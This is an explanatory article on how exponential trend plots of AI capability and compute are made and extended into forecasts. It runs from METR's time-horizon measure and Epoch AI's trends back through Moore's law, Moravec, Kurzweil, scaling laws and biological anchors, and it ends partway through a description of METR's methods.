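# Exponential trend plots of AI capability and their use as forecasts

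## How a trend plot becomes a forecast

A trend plot charts some measure of artificial intelligence (AI) against time. The measure may be a capability, such as a test score or the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, or an input, such as computing power. Each system appears as a dot at its release date. For several of these measures, the dots have stayed close to a straight line for years when plotted on a logarithmic axis, which shows exponential growth as a straight line. People extend the line to predict what AI will be able to do later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this as a distinct method. Its examples of organisations that use it are Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, and METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own.

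To turn a trend into a forecast, a forecaster chooses a measure, fits a curve to the data, extends the curve past the last data point, and says what the extended value would mean in the world. Each step calls for a different kind of judgement, and a mistake in any of them carries through to the forecast.

### Choosing a measure

The simplest plots show inputs such as computing power, which is naturally measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips that companies sell each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. To infer from these plots what the resulting systems can do, a forecaster also needs a theory of how computing power turns into ability.

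Test scores come closer to measuring ability, but no model can score above 100%, so a line through percentages has to flatten near the top even if the models keep improving at the same pace. Researchers avoid this by combining many tests into an index with no upper limit. At the frontier, Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends a similar index at 0.55 units a year and forecasts a gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. Index points have no everyday meaning, so the paper converts this gain into a task length of 17 weeks of work for a person, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that the data leave plausible) of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

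The best-known trend plot, METR's, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which a fitted curve predicts an even chance of success. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty rather than how long the system works. When a system with a five-hour horizon succeeds at a task, it typically finishes several times faster than the expert would.

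The choice of measure also partly determines the shape of the trend. The ECI rises by equal amounts each year, while the time horizon multiplies by equal factors, although both describe much the same progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon to make the two comparable, and both then lie near straight lines. Whether AI capability is growing exponentially therefore depends on the unit used to measure it.

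A trend plot also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI and METR have usually kept only those that beat every earlier release. In *Frontier training compute*, the writer Dror Poleg likewise charts the running maximum, which can flatten but cannot fall.

### Fitting a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's plot in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. If o3's dot were ten centimetres up a linear axis, GPT-2's would be three hundredths of a millimetre up, and the early part of the trend would be indistinguishable from the baseline.

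A logarithmic scale avoids this by making equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 2 to 4. Anything that multiplies by the same factor every year climbs the same distance every year, so exponential growth becomes a straight line that can be extended with a ruler. A logarithmic scale also makes real changes of pace easier to see, because they show up as kinks. On an ordinary axis, every exponential seems to shoot upward just before the present, and that bend comes only from the way the chart is drawn. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an online explainer, points to a kink in METR's data in 2024.

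The slope is usually summarized as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. Training compute, which grows fivefold a year, therefore doubles every 5.2 months, while a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 3.3-fold a year. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

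A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents a constant doubling time. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter and the line bends upward. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite value on a definite date. Hyperbolic curves have this property. If y is the logarithm of the time horizon, Epoch AI's hyperbolic version is y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which approaches infinity as the time t approaches t₀. A double exponential, y = a + b·e^(ct), also bends upward but stays finite at every date.

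An S-curve starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve, h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the inflection point, the time at which the curve begins to slow. At that point the curve has reached half of K.

Early on, an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it started out as, and even at its inflection point it is only a factor of two below. Single measurements are less precise than that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Several low points in a row would be stronger evidence of a slowdown than one.

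METR declines to fit a logistic curve, arguing that the data show no slowing and that, with only the left-hand side of the curve to fit, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to time-horizon data and predicts a plateau in the near future. Its curve passes closer to the existing data points than METR's does, but it has more adjustable parameters, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison is not rigorous.

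A fairer test is to hide the later data, fit each curve to the rest, and see which one best predicts the hidden data. Epoch AI did this with eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, including METR's, curves that sped up predicted the hidden data better than a single straight line. Several of these curves did about equally well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

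### Extending the line

If growth is exponential, the forecast needs only a starting value and a doubling time:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time in the same unit as t.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made this way. In January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon on METR's plot, about 5 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The formula gives a similar figure. For the 13 months from late November 2025 to the end of 2026, a doubling time of 7 months gives 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours, and a doubling time of 4 months gives 48 hours. Because recent models seemed to be improving faster than the long-run rate, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours. By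 early March she thought even that was much too low.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 18 hours | 48 hours |
| Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) | November 2028 | August 2027 |
| Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) | December 2030 | October 2028 |
| Growth over five years | about 380-fold | about 33,000-fold |

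Over five years, 5 hours grows to about one working year at the slower rate and about 80 working years at the faster rate.

The same dataset supports both slopes. In January 2026, METR's doubling time was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong forum post, draws three continuations of the plot: the original 7-month doubling, a 3.5-month doubling that fits the recent models, and a slowdown that returns to the 7-month doubling by the end of 2026.

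Solving the formula for the time needed to reach a horizon H gives d × log₂(H/h₀), the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. A difference in slope therefore changes the forecast date more when the target is further away. Going from 5 hours to 167 hours takes about five doublings. Each takes three months less on the steeper line, so the two dates are 15 months apart. A working year is between eight and nine doublings away, and the gap grows to 26 months.

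An error in the starting value matters less, because it moves every date by the same amount. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at a 7-month doubling time, however distant the target. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues had already pointed out that if the tasks happen to be easier for AI than their length suggests, every model's horizon will be too high together, which shifts the line without changing its slope. They were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

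That confidence covers measurement error but not the choice of period, which accounts for the difference between 196 and 89 days.

New data settle the question slowly, because the two lines in the table differ by only a factor of 2.6 at the end of 2026, while the top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom. Both lines have also passed 16 hours by then, and METR has called measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

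### Saying what the number means

The last step turns a number into a claim about the world, usually by means of a threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because a new employee begins to be useful after roughly that long. A system with such a horizon might therefore be able to learn the background to a job as a person does. Extending their trend line gave a central date of mid-2029 for software tasks of that length, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval accounts for noise in the data and some choices of method, but not for the chance that the trend changes or that results on test tasks do not carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to those two possibilities.

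A forecast can also describe a different quantity from the one plotted. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a 7-month doubling in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and concludes that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The trend measures task length, and the data don't show that doing tasks 5,000 times as long amounts to 5,000 times the capability, or what "5000 times more capable" would mean. The paper does add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

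### Describing a trend, betting on it and explaining it

People who argue over a trend plot may be arguing about different claims. One is that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which describes past measurements and can be checked against the data. Another is the forecast that they will keep doubling at that rate. The past trend gives the forecast some support, since a pattern that has lasted six years may well last a seventh, but it cannot show when the pattern will end. The 2026 review of forecasting methods suggests comparing several trends, such as computing power, test scores and task length, and trusting them more when they agree. That is sensible, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because growth in computing power helps drive the other two.

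Explaining what produces a trend helps identify the conditions under which it should continue. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers both an extrapolation and an explanation. A METR investigation had found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. If that acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She then examines the causes. Progress depends on computing power and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Each new idea is harder to find than the last, so AI has to contribute more and more to the researchers' work just to maintain the new pace.

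An account like this can be proved wrong in more ways than a fitted line, because it makes claims about the causes as well as the result. For example, if computing power drove time horizons in a simple way, slower growth in computing power should slow the growth of time horizons. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year from 2024, but time horizons on METR's plot grew faster from 2024 than they had before.

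## Trend plots before 2025: from Moore's law to scaling laws

### Moore's chart

The most famous trend plot in computing began with five data points published in 1965 by Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He wanted to show that integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon, would become cheap. For each year, he plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component, on a logarithmic scale. As Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, adding components at first makes each one cheaper because they share a package. Beyond a certain number, so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

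The points ran from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and the number of components doubled roughly every year. Moore extended the line to 1975 and got 65,000 components, which matches sixteen doublings from a single transistor in 1959 (65,536). He called the rate beyond the short term "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change within ten years. He also checked whether such a chip was physically possible, and found that 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch with the manufacturing tolerances of the day.

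The forecast came close, with the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counting nine doublings over the decade, one fewer than predicted. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, split the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had let engineers pack components about 32 times as densely, for a combined factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as using less of the surface for wiring and insulation.

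Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer, but he thought clever design could contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. Extrapolating the trend line would not have predicted this slowdown, because the data still fitted annual doubling well in 1975. The revised rate lasted. Modis (2012) observes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled every two years for four decades.

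Engineers repeatedly predicted the end of the trend. In the mid-1970s many of them warned that components three micrometres across were close to the limit, and articles in 1996 gave similar warnings about components 0.1 micrometres across. Both times the industry found ways around the obstacles, partly because it had adopted Moore's law as a target.

The law also came to mean more than Moore had plotted. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* describes how people extended it from the cheapest way to make chips to processor speed, the economics of computing and even social development. In the popular version, computing power doubles every 18 months. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's article, reports that the doubling time in the data is closer to three years. Over 30 years, computing power would grow about a millionfold at the shorter doubling time and about a thousandfold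 at the longer one.

### Computing power and the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used a chart of computing power to forecast AI. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) plotted 150 machines built since 1900 by how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 would buy. The points curved upward on a logarithmic scale. Computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, and by the late 1990s they seemed to be doubling every year.

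To estimate when machines would reach human level, Moravec placed the human brain on the same axis. He started with the retina because he could compare its work to that of robot vision programs. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s.

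Moravec found support in IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to the human brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it. This support is weak because he had no independent measurement of the brain's efficiency at chess.

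Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, later set out how his forecasts had changed:

| When he made the forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
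| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The two earliest dates assumed efforts on the scale of the Apollo programme or the nuclear weapons laboratories, but no such efforts were made. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold. Even large errors in that estimate can have a limited effect on this kind of forecast. A hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, so at one doubling a year it delays the forecast by less than seven years.

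They depend much more on the assumption that hardware is what limits AI. Moravec's evidence was that robots' abilities had tracked their computing power. A robot could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

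The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of chart famous. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 "famous calculators and computers" of the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Like Moravec's, his points bent upward on a logarithmic scale, and he fitted a double exponential:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y. For 2023 the formula gives about 10^16. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, so he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. From 2000 onward his figures also assume a cheaper kind of calculation, suited to neural networks, which he estimated would multiply the number of calculations $1,000 buys by at least 100, equivalent to about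 six years of progress. *The Singularity Is Near Appendix*, from his 2005 book, halves the estimate of the brain's computing power but keeps the 2023 date. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly claimed that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He predicts that the "Singularity", a period of change too fast for people to follow, will come in 2045.

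The hardware did not arrive on time. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022, cost $1,600, or roughly $1,000 in 2001 money. It performs about 8 × 10^13 standard operations a second, about 1/240 of the required number. Even in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use, it falls short by a factor of about 30.

Whether the trend slowed depends on which hardware is counted. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing power per dollar had risen about tenfold every four years over a quarter of a century, but that over the latest six to eight years the rate had slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also counted new types of chip and cloud computing, and dated the slowdown to the mid-2010s. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*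 extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 and concludes that the trend has continued "essentially unabated", though the chart covers so many powers of ten that a hundredfold gap is easy to overlook.

Choosing which machines to plot also involves judgement, since a list of famous computers is not a random sample. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* reports difficulty tracing the data behind a later version of Kurzweil's chart. Agreement with other long-run series is also weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts points out that one of the best-known series, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, takes much of its data from Moravec.

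Other critics accepted the hardware trend but doubted the conclusion. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that human-level AI also needs software, and that writing it would take an understanding of the brain that science was unlikely to reach by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out his argument. Kurzweil had conceded that hardware alone was not enough, and expected scientists to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design. Allen was right that hardware was not enough, but wrong that the software would require understanding the brain. Researchers instead made most of their progress by training large neural networks on data, which took enormous amounts of computing power.

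### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's weakest chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plotted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis showed how long before the present each event happened, and the other showed the time until the next event. Both axes were logarithmic, and the points fell near a straight line.

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions on the scale of agriculture or the telephone should by then have been arriving about once a week. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming. Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that this one showed only that change had accelerated in the past. He was right about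 the mathematics, but this means that the chart can't be used as a forecast, even though it is called a countdown.

The chart's construction makes a straight line likely in any case. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that charts with two logarithmic axes easily produce one. If a historian lists about as many events from the past 100 years as from the 900 years before that, and about as many from the 9,000 years before those, the gaps between events grow in proportion to their distance from the present, and the points line up. A historian in 1500 who remembered recent events better than distant ones would have drawn much the same chart, with the countdown ending in 1500.

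Theodore Modis, the physicist who compiled the data for one of Kurzweil's central milestone graphs, himself described serious weaknesses in it. He had gathered 302 milestones from 15 timelines and grouped them into 28. He admitted that one timeline came without dates, so he added them himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that some entries came from a class assignment posted online. He also suggested that fading memory alone could explain why milestones seem to cluster near the present. An exponential fitted to his data predicted the next milestone in 2009 and a new one every six days by 2022.

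Modis believed that every exponential in nature turns out to be the start of an S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows one, but argued that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. Mechanical calculators had given way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the overall growth had continued. Modis answered that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

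That may be true, but it leaves the timing open, and Modis's own forecasts fared badly. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population. By 2024, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 68% of the world was online. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold from its 2012 level before it stopped. Intel's Poulson processor, released that year, had about 3 billion transistors. Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, had 57 billion.

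### From hardware to training runs

Moravec and Kurzweil had plotted how much computing power a buyer could afford, but in 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI plotted how much researchers had used in the largest AI training runs. Their *AI and Compute* put the year on the horizontal axis and the total number of operations in each run on a logarithmic vertical axis. The total rose by a factor of 300,000 from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program, doubling every 3.4 months. At Moore's two-year doubling, it would have risen only sevenfold.

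Hardware was not improving fast enough to explain this growth, so most of it had to come from higher spending. Within months, Ryan Carey of AI Impacts estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much governments or companies were willing to pay. A 3.4-month doubling time multiplies compute by 11.5 a year. If compute per dollar rises tenfold every four years, spending still has to grow 6.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 million to more than $100 billion in five years.

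Amodei and Hernandez had acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. It slowed almost at once, and the spending objection had correctly identified its weak point. Had the trend continued until OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, the model would have used over 100,000 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. By Epoch AI's estimates, it used roughly a hundred times as much. Training compute kept growing exponentially, but at the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI measures for language models since 2020, far below the 11.5-fold rate of the original trend.

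### Scaling laws

*AI and Compute* showed how much computing power went into training and left open what came out. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University addressed that in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, an error score that is lower the more probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. With both axes logarithmic, loss fell along a straight line as they increased the compute, the amount of data or the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For compute, C, the relation was

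L ∝ C^(−0.05)

as long as they chose the best model size for each budget. The exponent is small: ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. What impressed researchers was the regularity, since some of the lines stayed straight over more than seven powers of ten. A laboratory could train small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before paying for it.

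Kaplan's team also concluded that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Laboratories followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They argued that the error came partly from how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. The team had reduced it on the same schedule for long and short training runs, so models trained on less data did worse than they could have. To test their correction, Hoffmann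 and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of Gopher, on more than four times the data with the same compute, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

Their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens was

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where A and B are constants and E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With E in the formula, the line has to bend as the loss approaches it. Kaplan's team had expected something of the kind. They calculated that two of their own straight lines would contradict each other at a compute budget that GPT-4 later exceeded. So the regularity was real, but a straight line over seven powers of ten had still hidden a mistake about how to spend the money and did not show where it would bend.

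Both scaling-law formulas relate error to resources and contain no dates, so they would hold equally well if the next tenfold increase in compute took one year or fifty. People often cite them as forecasts of AI progress, but a forecaster who wants a date has to add a trend in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, for example, Kaplan's exponent implies that the loss falls by about 8% a year. Neither paper offers a formula for what a model with 8% less loss can do.

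### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, combined these pieces in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a model that capable, whereas Moravec had asked when a machine could run as fast as a brain.

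Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model. The smallest anchor was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, about 10^24 operations, and the largest was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. The estimates in between were based on how much data a neural network of the brain's size would need. She gave each anchor a weight, then projected hardware prices, spending, and how far improved algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given result. This produced a probability for each year, with a median of about 2050.

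Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, objected that the method had been tried before. According to *Hans Moravec*, an entry in an online wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, he pointed to Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010. Moravec had based it on growth in processing power and an estimate of the brain's computing power. He got the processing power almost exactly right, but human-level AI did not appear. (Moravec himself wrote that he expected a $10,000 machine to have this power by 2020 or 2030, so the 2010 date presumably refers to supercomputers.) Yudkowsky concluded that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a quite different kind of system needs. Cotra's range of 17 powers of ten allowed for much of that uncertainty, but it also made her median depend heavily on the weights she chose.

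The report's forecast turned out to be too slow, and in 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040. The report's least accurate input was the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Over five years, a halving time of two and a half years reduces the compute needed fourfold, while one of eight months reduces it about 180-fold. The error is understandable because few measurements existed in 2020, but it is as large as a serious mistake about the brain would have been. Because the model was explicit, readers can identify which input was wrong.

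### Straight lines and school grades

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 was plausible and that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". His graph showed "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He estimated that each factor roughly tripled every year, so effective compute grew about tenfold annually.

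Beside the vertical axis of his chart, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He argued that another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute by the end of 2027 would bring a similar jump in ability, producing a model that could do the work of an AI researcher. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as letting models use tools and work through problems in steps, and named a shortage of training data as a possible obstacle.

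The straight line on this graph still plots an input, compute. The claim about capability comes from the labels comparing models to humans, which Aschenbrenner placed by judgement. GPT-4 could pass examinations that most high-school students would fail, yet it could not reliably carry out an errand that took an afternoon. A reader could accept every number on the compute axis and still place the "AI researcher" label two or even ten years later.

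The obvious remedy was to plot test scores instead, but these cannot exceed 100%. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2024. The best scores instead levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the official answers were wrong. A reader could easily have mistaken this for a slowdown in AI progress.

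A test is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder one. Models score low on the new test at first, and its line on a plot does not connect to the old one. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the field was "literally running out of benchmarks". A plot of such tests is a row of short S-curves, each showing when models mastered one set of questions.

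Games such as chess had long had a better measure, the Elo rating, which depends on who beats whom and has no upper limit. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) shows the ratings of chess programs rising in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while the hardware, which Kurzweil would have plotted, improved exponentially. But an Elo rating requires opponents, and a chess rating doesn't measure whether a program can fix a bug or write a report. For general AI systems, forecasters lacked a measure that had no ceiling, applied to many kinds of work and came in units that people already understood. METR's time horizon, published in March 2025, was an attempt at such a measure.

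## How METR's time-horizon plot is made

METR measures a time horizon by giving the same tasks to people and to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands on a computer and see the results. A task's length is the time people take to complete it. METR then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures to show how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), length was a natural scale for what agents could do because they often seemed to have the skills and knowledge for single steps but failed to string many steps together.

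### Building the tasks

The March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. METR wrote the remaining 66, called software atomic actions (SWAA), for the study. Each is a single decision or completion that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds.

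| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics card |

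Kwa and colleagues judge that the tasks that take about ten minutes begin to resemble a meaningful step in a real software project, and that those that take about an hour begin to resemble a small project that someone might pay for.

METR added the shortest tasks so that the plot could reach back to 2019. In exploratory work, it had used only HCAST and RE-Bench to test nine models from 2023 and 2024. The time horizon doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone, so any extrapolation would have been fragile. Older models could provide more data points, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute. METR therefore wrote tasks short enough for them, and finished writing before it saw any AI attempt the tasks. The older models fit the newer trend. Horizons doubled every 191 days from 2023 to 2025 without the short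 tasks, and every 212 days from 2019 to 2025 with them.

A program scores every task, so the suite includes only work with a clear criterion of success. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs and contain what an outsider needs to know. METR checked that at least one person could complete each task, and it keeps most of them private so that AI companies don't train models on them. Many tasks come in families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of four tasks counts twice as much as a standalone task instead of four times as much.

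### Timing people

METR had professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the longer tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and worked in the same computer environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. Altogether, people made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They made 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench and succeeded in 286.

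For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. With n successful attempts, that is the nth root of the product of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the logarithms of the times, so it suits a method that treats equal multiples as equal steps. It also keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

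METR leaves failed attempts out of this calculation, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. The time limit is a problem for the longest tasks because no successful attempt can exceed it. Where METR had no successful attempt, it estimated the time from informal trial runs and similar tasks. It did this for 21 of the HCAST tasks in the original study.

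METR used a different rule for RE-Bench because its problems have no natural finishing point. It set the length of each problem at eight hours, and a model had to reach the average score of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours.

All these times are for people who are new to the project. METR compares these people to a new employee or a freelancer and thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would take in an everyday job. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour horizon on the contractors' scale could therefore correspond to less than half an hour for a maintainer.

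### Running the models

A language model on its own only produces text, so METR places it inside a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. METR's basic scaffold lets a model run Python code and shell commands. Before the real test, METR tries each new model on a separate set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability, such as a misread output format.

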